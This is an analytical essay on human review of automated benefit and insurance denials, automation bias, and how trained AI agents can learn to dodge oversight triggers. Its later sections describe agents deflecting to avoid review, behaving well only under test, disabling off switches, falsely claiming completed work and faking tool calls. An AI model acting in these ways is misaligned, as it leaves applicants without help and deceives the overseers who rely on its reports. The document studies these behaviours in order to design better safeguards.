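Human review at the US health insurer Cigna seems to have met none of these conditions. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PXDX system, which compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis. Company doctors then signed denials in batches for the claims that didn't match. Former employees said that the doctors never saw the patients' records, and one recalled that denying 50 claims took about 10 seconds.

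According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors issued more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 15 minutes a case, the same denials would have occupied more than 220 full-time doctors, so the executive who designed the system was right that proper review would have required hiring many more. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

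Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denies no care, because the patient has already had the test. ProPublica later reported that when a congressional committee chair wrote to Cigna, a spokesperson welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators and correct what the company called mischaracterizations. Cigna told CBS News that a lawsuit over the system was "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. Cigna's point about care is fair, but making a patient pay a bill that her insurance covers is still a wrongful decline.

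PXDX was a matching program, not an AI agent, and the doctors' speed is probably enough to explain why they didn't correct wrongful denials. Speed doesn't explain the outcome of one patient's appeal as easily. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor evidently looked at his records, but upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer approved the claim seven months after the test.

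### Automation bias

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to miss an error in front of her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she misses a problem that the system didn't flag.

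A proposed denial can cause errors of both commission and omission. The caseworker makes an error of commission if she sees the pay slip but still accepts the agent's conclusion that proof of income is missing. She makes an error of omission if she never searches the old case number because nothing in the file prompted her to. Reading the denial first also leads her to look for flaws in the agent's reasoning instead of working out whether the applicant is entitled, and she may not find any if the summary is tidy.

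Stanford researchers raise the same concern about insurers in Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. They warn that a reviewer may anchor on an AI-written summary she reads first, or feel pressure from her organization to side with the tool. They also say no study has compared wrongful denials in reviews with and without AI. The best evidence therefore comes from other kinds of decisions.

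### How often people overrule wrong advice

An older study of mammograms comes closest to measuring this directly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

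| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a bad suggestion. But the study compared bad suggestions with good ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

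A 2025 trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

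*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy on a simulated diagnostic task significantly below the level without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to AI outputs that are harder to check.

People did badly at catching discrimination, which is hard to check in a single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research center had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they weren't rubber-stamping it, but they rejected the biased AI's advice no more often than the fair AI's. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

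Reviewers do much better when they can check the advice against a document. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al. (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where only 6% of defendants respond. A court clerk or attorney is often the only person who checks the debt buyer's claim, just as a caseworker may be the only person who checks a denial that nobody appeals.

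The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each legal requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and quoted the passage in the case file that supported it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some. Each group did 18 reviews of cases where the debt buyer had asked for too much money. Assisted students objected in 17 of them and unassisted students in 11.

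The court itself did far worse. It granted all 92 default judgment requests in a random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, whereas the students had up to ten minutes, a checklist and 80 minutes of training. This suggests that time and a clear task matter at least as much as the reviewer's expertise.

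But quoting sources helps a reviewer check only what the agent found. An agent that reports "no proof of income" has no passage to quote. At most, it can list the places it searched, and the caseworker has to notice which place is missing.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the written rules for what counts. A caseworker might similarly spot a wrong income figure in a denial but accept an exclusion that the eligibility rules don't support.

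Caseworkers, who are trained and have real responsibilities, may defer less readily than these online workers, who are paid by the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while most of the nine used people with no stake in the outcome. However, the mammogram study shows that expertise alone isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

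### Better detection or better review

These results don't give a correction rate for benefit denials, so take an invented one. The benefits office wrongly declines 500 requests a month. Its triggers catch 80% of them, or 400, and reviewers overturn 60% of those. The office therefore corrects

500 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 240,

and 260 wrongful declines stand. In 100 of these, no trigger fired. In the other 160, a person looked at the case and upheld the error.

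| Change | Wrongful declines caught | Corrected | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 240 | 260 |
| Triggers catch 90% | 450 | 270 | 230 |
| Reviewers overturn 70% | 400 | 280 | 220 |
| Triggers catch all of them | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Reviewers overturn all they see | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Triggers catch 95%, but hurried reviewers overturn 50% | 475 | 238 | 262 |

Improving review corrects more cases here than improving detection. Each additional percentage point of review accuracy corrects four more cases, while each additional point of detection corrects three, because reviewers correct only 60% of the cases they receive. In general, the office corrects more cases per point by raising whichever rate is lower. For partial grants, where triggers might catch only 30%, an additional point of detection would correct twice as many cases as an additional point of review accuracy.

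The 30 extra corrections from better detection are probably an overestimate, since the cases a more sensitive trigger adds are likely to be subtle ones that reviewers also find hard. A more sensitive trigger also lengthens the queue. In the last row of the table, the office catches 75 more wrongful declines but corrects slightly fewer than before, because the added workload makes its reviewers less careful. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, so an office should measure this effect instead of assuming it.

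### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

The benefit of the review rule depends on what the office would have done without it. If the office would have used the agent unsupervised, reversing 240 wrongful refusals is a clear gain. But suppose it would have considered that too risky and kept its human staff, who wrongly declined 200 people a month. By making the agent acceptable, the rule would then have raised uncorrected errors from 200 to 260 a month.

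*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests they can't. Green argues that the policies therefore give officials and the public a false sense of security, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. He adds that the policies also shift blame from the managers who chose the system to the employee who signs the decision.

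The state insurance laws and the clinician requirement in Medicare's WISeR pilot rest on the same assumption. Green also considers requiring "meaningful" oversight, but the policies he examined don't define the term, and the features they associate with it do little to help. In the studies he cites, people who could override an algorithm often made its decisions worse, and explanations sometimes increased their trust in wrong advice. Training and instructions to verify the output didn't eliminate automation bias.

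Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when making the decision. A caseworker, by contrast, can look up a pay slip. The study of default judgments, published later, supports the view that people can review software's output well when the answer is in the file. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

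The harm an override can do also depends on its direction. Green reports that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. A caseworker who receives only proposed denials can do less harm by overriding them, since the worst result is approving a request that should have been denied.

These objections don't refute his main argument, because it concerns the burden of proof. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to present evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence for public review and approval. An office that doesn't know whether its reviewers overturn 60% or 10% of wrongful denials lacks that evidence. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of large health insurers in a 2024 survey across 16 states used AI for some purpose, and that many don't document how accurate their models are.

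### Safeguards for the review

An office could hide the agent's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that found people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide first. Seeing the recommendation afterward can still help. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. If the office records the caseworker's decisions before and after she sees the recommendation, it can count how often she abandons a correct judgment for the agent's wrong one. Researchers measure automation bias the same way.

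Even when the agent's recommendation is hidden, caseworkers may know what it is, because the queue may contain only proposed denials. To make it harder to guess, the office would have to mix in some requests that the agent recommended granting. Adding one proposed grant for every four proposed denials would increase the number of reviews by 25%, and a caseworker who always guessed "denial" would still be right 80% of the time. Hiding the recommendation also doesn't supply evidence missing from the agent's file, so the caseworker should search the records herself before she opens it.

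Seeding known errors means adding cases known to be wrongful denials to the queue, such as altered copies of old cases that can't trigger a real notice. This directly measures the share of wrongful denials that each reviewer catches, and few methods measure it better. The trials with physicians used planted errors to measure automation bias, so they aren't evidence that planted errors make reviewers more careful. Seeding also takes a fair number of cases, because a reviewer who catches 30 of 50 could have a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

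A reviewer's score also depends on the choice of seeds. A reviewer who catches errors at the rates Beck and colleagues found would score 77% if nine in ten seeds were garbled numbers, and 36% if nine in ten were misapplied rules. The office should report results separately for each type of error and draw the seeds from cases its caseworkers have gotten wrong.

Requiring written reasons could backfire if the office asks for them only when a reviewer disagrees with the agent. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than workers who only had to click. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also changed fewer figures that were already right. But an office that considers a wrongful denial 12.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant shouldn't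 accept more wrongful denials in return for fewer wrongful grants.

The office should therefore require at least as much writing to uphold a denial as to overturn it. On a useful form, caseworkers would have to state where they searched and which rule the applicant fails to meet; "I agree with the agent" wouldn't be enough. This recommendation is an inference from the experiment, which tested entering a number rather than writing reasons. Caseworkers may well paste in the same sentence every time.

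There is more direct support for showing the reviewer how reliable the advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a colored warning light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefits office could copy the warning light, but it may show green for a wrongful denial if the other models rate the advice using the same incomplete file.

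Paying for accuracy is less promising on current evidence. Beck and colleagues offered a 75-pence bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers and found no meaningful effect, though a larger bonus might work. The experiment didn't test removing a reward for speed.

### What an overturn rate can show

Most offices already have the data to calculate how often each reviewer overturns the agent. The figure is cheap but easy to misread. Suppose five reviewers each receive 1,000 proposed denials, of which 300 are wrongful:

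| Reviewer | Wrongful denials overturned | Correct denials overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Checks the file but misses some errors | 180 | 20 | 20% |
| Overturns one case in five at random | 60 | 140 | 20% |
| Makes no mistakes | 300 | 0 | 30% |
| Grants everything | 300 | 700 | 100% |

Two reviewers have the same overturn rate, but one corrects three times as many errors. A low rate might mean that reviewers approve every denial they receive, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If the agent improved until only 20 of the 1,000 denials were wrongful, the flawless reviewer's overturn rate would fall to 2%.

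A high overturn rate is just as ambiguous, because it can come from careful reviewers and a bad agent or from reviewers who overturn too much. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found the second pattern in language models that reviewed answers to questions. A model that checked its own work rejected 35% of the answers that were already right, and its accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but did improve accuracy, because a larger share of its rejections led to a useful correction. Human reviewers may behave differently, but their overturns also improve accuracy only if they correct more decisions than they make wrong.

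A minimum overturn rate would make matters worse. Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. A caseworker who had to overturn 20% of her cases could meet the target by picking cases at random.

The overturn rate is still useful for comparing reviewers who receive randomly assigned cases. If colleagues overturn 20% and one reviewer has overturned none of her last 100, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and a manager should find out whether she opens the files. When two reviewers have different rates, the office needs cases with known answers to learn who is right. It can use seeded cases or have several people independently decide a random sample. Worledge and colleagues used the second method, taking the majority view of three trained annotators for each requirement. The sample has to include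 correct denials as well as wrongful ones, because otherwise a reviewer who grants everything would get a perfect score.

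## How an agent can learn to avoid the triggers

Even a caseworker who never makes a mistake can correct only the declines that reach her. If the office keeps training its agent after installing a trigger, the agent may learn to set it off less often. It could do that by helping more people, which is what the office wants, or by declining in ways the trigger doesn't detect.

### A three-action example

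Suppose an applicant is entitled to help and the agent can end her case in three ways. The agent gets 5 points for closing the case, however it ends, and loses points for the time it spends: 4 for full help, 1 for an open refusal, and 2 for a vague deflection, such as sending a link to the eligibility rules and marking the case "resolved". This leaves 1 point for helping, 4 for refusing, and 3 for deflecting, so the agent learns to refuse.

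The office then sends every open refusal to a caseworker and charges the agent 6 points each time.

| Action | No charge | Charge on refusals | Charge on refusals and deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open refusal | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Vague deflection | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| What the agent learns to do | Refuse | Deflect | Help |

When only refusals carry a penalty, the agent switches to deflection. Any penalty above 1 is enough to cause the switch, and a larger one wouldn't reverse it, because deflection would still earn 2 points more than help. The agent also switches if the office intends no penalty but doesn't count a case that goes to a caseworker as closed by the agent, because a refusal then earns −1.

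Applicants can end up worse off than if the office had reviewed refusals without penalizing the agent for them. Suppose 100 applicants are entitled to help and caseworkers overturn 60% of wrongful refusals, as in the earlier example. If the agent openly refuses all 100, 60 get help. If it switches to avoiding the trigger, none do, yet the office's reports show refusals falling from 100 to zero and caseworkers with time to spare.

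### Which training methods respond to overrides

The example assumes that the agent learns from the charge. Whether it does depends on the training method. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which methods produce agents that learn to avoid a supervisor's overrides and which produce agents that ignore them.

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that an action leads from one state to another, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it picks each action in a given state. The standard model assumes that the action the agent picks is always carried out.

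Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds

P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s). Suppose the benefits agent has found no pay slip, and its policy is to deny with probability 70%, search again with probability 20% and file a ticket with probability 10%. A shield that turns denials into tickets changes these to 0%, 20% and 80%. P_A can also depend on how the agent would behave in other states, so the model covers a supervisor who tests the agent on one task before trusting it with another.

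An agent that responds to overrides has two ways to avoid them. It can change what it does now, for example by deflecting instead of refusing. Or it can move to a state where overrides are less likely, for example by getting a claim filed as a general question that the shield doesn't cover. Langlois and Everitt call the pressure to do the first an adversarial policy incentive and the pressure to do the second an adversarial state incentive.

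| Training method | How it learns | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimates the value of each executed action, assuming the best available action comes next | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | As above, but assumes that its own policy picks the next action | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | As above, but uses the next action actually executed | Avoids states where it expects overrides later, but ignores the override at the current step |
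| Evolution strategies | Tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn most | Avoids overrides in both ways |

Q-learning ignores overrides because it updates the estimated value of the action that was executed. When the shield replaces a denial with a ticket, the result changes the estimate for filing a ticket but not the estimate for denying, so the agent keeps proposing denials. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for an environment without overrides, provided that every action continues to be executed in every state. A shield that blocks every denial violates this condition, because the agent never observes the reward for a denial.

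### An agent that behaves well only when tested

The main experiment gave agents a choice between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In either setting, they could complete the task or exploit a flaw in its scoring. Completing it earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Before letting an agent act in reality, a supervisor checked what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ended up in the setting it hadn't chosen.

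| Training method | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (Intended behavior) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Each method produced the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy needed far more training than the others, but it found the policy with the highest expected reward under the task's rules. Its agent behaves well in the test, then exploits the flaw once the supervisor lets it through.

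Langlois and Everitt describe the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents as arguably the best of these, even though they earn the least reward, because the supervisor can see what is wrong with them. The same goes for a benefits agent that keeps proposing refusals and getting caught. It makes work for caseworkers, but the applicants get a review and the office learns that the agent's reward is faulty.

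Two smaller experiments showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which it mostly moved at random. The agents trained with methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored the drink's effect on their later actions just as they ignored the supervisor. Agents trained with the other two methods avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

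### What this means for language-model agents

These results don't show how a language-model agent would respond to a handoff trigger. The test worlds were tiny, and developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring runs. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, on a toy problem where the override favored whichever actions the agent rarely chose. REINFORCE averaged −0.54 points, compared with −0.46 for the methods that ignored the override and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. They say REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other methods and leave the explanation to future work.

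*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), a robotics paper, shows that a policy-gradient learner gets no training signal from steps where a fixed controller takes over. The learner may therefore stay unreliable in the situations that trigger interventions most often.

So a lot depends on how the trainer records a blocked refusal:

- If the trainer credits the ticket that replaced it, the agent has no direct reason to stop proposing refusals.
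- If the trainer leaves the step out, the agent learns nothing from it. It can still learn from its other cases that deflecting earns more than helping.
- If the trainer credits the refusal with whatever reward followed, the agent learns that refusals pay badly and looks for something better.

The third is probably the most common for language-model agents. The transcript contains the agent's attempt to deny, the shield's reply looks like any other tool result, and the final score applies to everything the agent wrote. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes that training often gives a single reward to an entire run. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning would take an override into account if the trainer treated it as part of the environment. It is therefore prudent to expect a language-model agent to learn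 from the charge, as in the three-action example, but this is an inference that the experiments described here don't test.

An office that rents its model and never trains it can still end up with an agent that avoids the triggers. Suppose a manager tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest handoffs. This is a small evolution strategy, the kind of search that found the deceptive policy in the experiment, and it requires no access to the model's internals. If one version happens to make the agent deflect more, the manager will tend to choose it.

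The problem extends beyond handoff rules, since training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide misbehavior instead of stopping it.

### When penalizing interventions works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that deliberately teaches agents to avoid interventions. This training made the agents safer. SAILR trains an agent under supervision so that it can later work unsupervised.

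SAILR has a backup policy μ that is reasonably safe, such as a controller that brings a robot to a stop. Software estimates Q̄(s, a), the risk of ending up in an unsafe state after action a if the backup takes over from there. It steps in when the agent's proposed action is riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold η:

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η.

The backup then takes control. For training purposes, the agent's run ends there with a penalty of 1 point and no chance to earn more. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train the agent to avoid interventions, because avoiding them is part of earning a high reward.

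Wagener and colleagues prove that the risk of failure after the supervision ends is at most

Q̄(start) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

when σ + η is small. The first term is the estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start. The symbol σ stands for how far the software may underestimate risk at any one step, and ε for how far the agent falls short of the best policy under the penalized training. With a discount factor of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so an error of only 0.001 a step can add 10 percentage points to the bound. There is a similar limit on lost performance, which grows with how often the interventions would have blocked the best policy.

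The proof also requires that whenever the rule blocks an action, the agent has at least one allowed alternative in the same state. Under that condition, the best policy for the penalized training never triggers an intervention. If the rule sometimes blocks every option, the agent may accept the penalty in order to collect rewards beforehand.

In one experiment, a simulated running robot earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. One version of the rule for blocking actions checked only the predicted height after the next action. The robot never broke the height limit in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this version probably left the robot in positions where every action was blocked. A rule that planned several steps ahead produced agents that stayed safe after it was removed.

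### Why avoidance helps in one case and hurts in the other

In both the SAILR experiments and the three-action example, the agent learns to avoid intervention. The robot's rule was designed to cover every action that would make a fall or other failure more likely, so the easiest way to avoid it is to move safely. The benefits office's trigger covers refusals but not deflections, so the agent can avoid it by deflecting, which also leaves the applicant without help. In SAILR's terms, the office's rule classifies a deflection as safe when it is almost certain to cause the harm, so σ is close to 1 and the guarantee is useless.

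If the trigger also catches deflections, as in the last column of the first table, helping becomes the agent's best option. Avoidance is then harmless, or even useful, because the agent can avoid the trigger only by doing its job. Such a trigger is much harder to build for casework than for robots. Software can measure the height of a robot's leg, but the monitors described earlier often miss vague answers and partial grants.

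The requirement for an acceptable alternative also matters because the agent needs a correct action that carries no penalty. If an applicant isn't entitled to benefits, helping fully would mean granting them wrongly, and penalizing every refusal would punish the agent for a correct decision. The agent could instead send a caseworker the proposed denial and the evidence for it. Without an option like this, it has a reason to deflect people it should openly turn down.

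### Six forms of avoidance

| Form | What it might look like at the benefits office | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Your claim can't move forward right now" instead of a phrase on the monitor's list | Hypothetical |
| Stalling | Asking again for a pay slip that is already on file | Observed in AI agents |
| False resolution | Marking a renewal "resolved" when the benefit hasn't changed | Observed in AI agents |
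| Overstated confidence | Reporting 98% for a denial that is 70% likely to be right | Observed in AI agents |
| Discouraging the request | Telling someone that people in her position rarely qualify, so that she never applies | Suggestive evidence from human organizations |
| Needless transfer | Passing a slow case to someone else to get rid of it | Observed in AI agents |

"Observed" means that AI agents have behaved this way, not that they learned to because of a trigger. The stalling and needless transfers appeared in customer-service benchmarks, and the overconfidence appeared in tests of when models escalate. The agents in those studies may simply have been bad at the task.

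The nearest examples from human organizations are the dismissal gap in Medicare Advantage appeals and the requests that doctors may never have made under WISeR. A program that discourages requests has fewer denials to review, but neither example proves that anyone avoided review on purpose.

Two experiments come closer to showing agents learning to avoid the triggers. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained a model on phone-support tasks, where it could make progress by using its own tools or by guiding the customer. It found that training drifted toward whichever route was easiest and weakened the agent's use of its own tools. A change to the training signal counteracted the drift. Guiding a customer is often right, but a benefits agent that drifted this way might ask the applicant for a document it should search for itself.

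*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) measured how often an agent's written answers to customers contained unsupported claims. One reward setting lowered that rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, but the agent also answered fewer requests in writing. The drop may overstate the gain, because an agent can lower the rate by giving fewer written answers to hard questions. The tradeoff isn't inevitable, since the final agent had both the lowest rate of unsupported claims (8.6%) and the highest share of written answers (88.9%).

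### False completion reports

False resolution is the best documented of the six forms. *MCAIR* (2026) gives it a compact definition. Let φ_exec be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and let φ_report be 1 if its final report claims completion. The report is false when

φ_exec < φ_report.

When an agent fails and admits the failure, φ_exec = φ_report = 0, so its report is honest. This is the useful kind of failure for a handoff rule, because the admission can set off the trigger.

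Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, covering eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 753 of the failures they said they couldn't do the task, offered a transfer or otherwise left it open, and in 616 they claimed success. The remaining 361 were unclear. A trigger that fires only when the agent admits failure would therefore miss more than a third of the failures in this sample.

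| Type of task | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Phone support | 442 | 3% | 79% |

The phone-support figure is encouraging. In those tasks, the simulated customer can check whether the phone works, which makes it harder for the agent to keep up a false claim. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only one of the three areas allows such a check and that area also differs from the others in other ways. Still, a benefits office could easily let applicants see the state of their case and report if nothing has changed.

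GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, even though it reasons at length before answering. It tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These figures probably include some honest mistakes. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, so an agent that changed a booking but got one detail wrong would count as falsely claiming success. That is still a problem for the customer, but it is different from doing nothing and calling the case resolved.

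A second set of runs used older models on tasks such as sending payments and managing music playlists. Among 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded an outcome, it recorded success in 75.8%. This share was 88.2% on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Another 3,120 runs stopped partway with no outcome recorded. Some of those agents may have given up, but a run can also stop because of a crash or a step limit.

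### Stopping early on tasks the agent could finish

Agents also sometimes report success when something prevents them from finishing. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) removed files and broke tools, and found that all 11 agents it tested sometimes hid the problem, for example by inventing the contents of a file they had failed to download. An office might hope to avoid this by keeping its systems working.

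Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents finish tasks when nothing prevents them from doing so. They asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code, all small enough for the model to read in full. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread.

| What the agent reported in the 774 incomplete runs | Runs | Share |
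|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Requiring agents to split the work among helper agents made reviews more thorough, but every model still misled the user in at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

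The tasks were made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary casework. But the same kind of error matters there. If an agent writes "searched all records" after searching under only one case number, a caseworker will think the pay slip is missing. The handoff record should therefore take its list of searches from the tool log, not the agent's account, and the agent must not be able to edit that log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

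Agents in ordinary software work make similar claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 of the false claims it studied (69.3%) as overstating what the agent's work achieved. In one case, the agent reported that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, although its code skipped a required step for some database tables.

### Does training cause the false reports?

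Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have caused the behavior, but they didn't test either. The grader may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing report, in which case training rewards the report. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from reporting it. The agent's habit of claiming completion would then cause trouble only when the work became tedious.

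The first has some indirect support. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short tasks learned to stop too soon even when they had time to continue. An efficiency reward could plausibly have the same effect, since it rewards the agent for stopping.

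Advani's tests show how a grader could go wrong. He asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, using several sets of instructions. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. When the judges compared a false success with an admitted failure, they usually rated the false success as more complete because they relied on how confident the closing message sounded.

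A simple program that counts word patterns did much better. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, and half of its flags were correct. But it learned from agents that had no reason to avoid it. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in the confident style of a success, which changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in about 20–25% of cases. If an office used either one to score its agent during training, the agent could score higher by sounding as if it had finished the job than by admitting that the applicant still needed help.

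## Rewards and audits that make avoidance unprofitable

In the three-action example, the agent deflected because a vague answer earned it 3 points and full help earned 1. The office can remove this advantage by auditing cases the agent has closed and charging it for each deflection found. If the office catches a deflection with probability r and charges L points for it, deflecting earns 3 − rL on average. Helping pays more when

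3 − rL < 1, which means rL > 2.

If L, the penalty for a caught deflection, is 6, the same as the office's existing penalty for a refusal, then r, the share of deflections the office catches, has to be above one third. If the office catches only 5% of deflections, L has to be above 40.

The value of r depends on how many cases the office audits and how often its auditors recognize deflections. If they check 5% of cases and recognize 60% of the deflections among them, r is 3%, and L has to be above 67. To keep L at 6 with the same recognition rate, the office would have to check 56% of its 10,000 monthly cases. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 1,390 hours a month, compared with 125 hours for a 5% sample.

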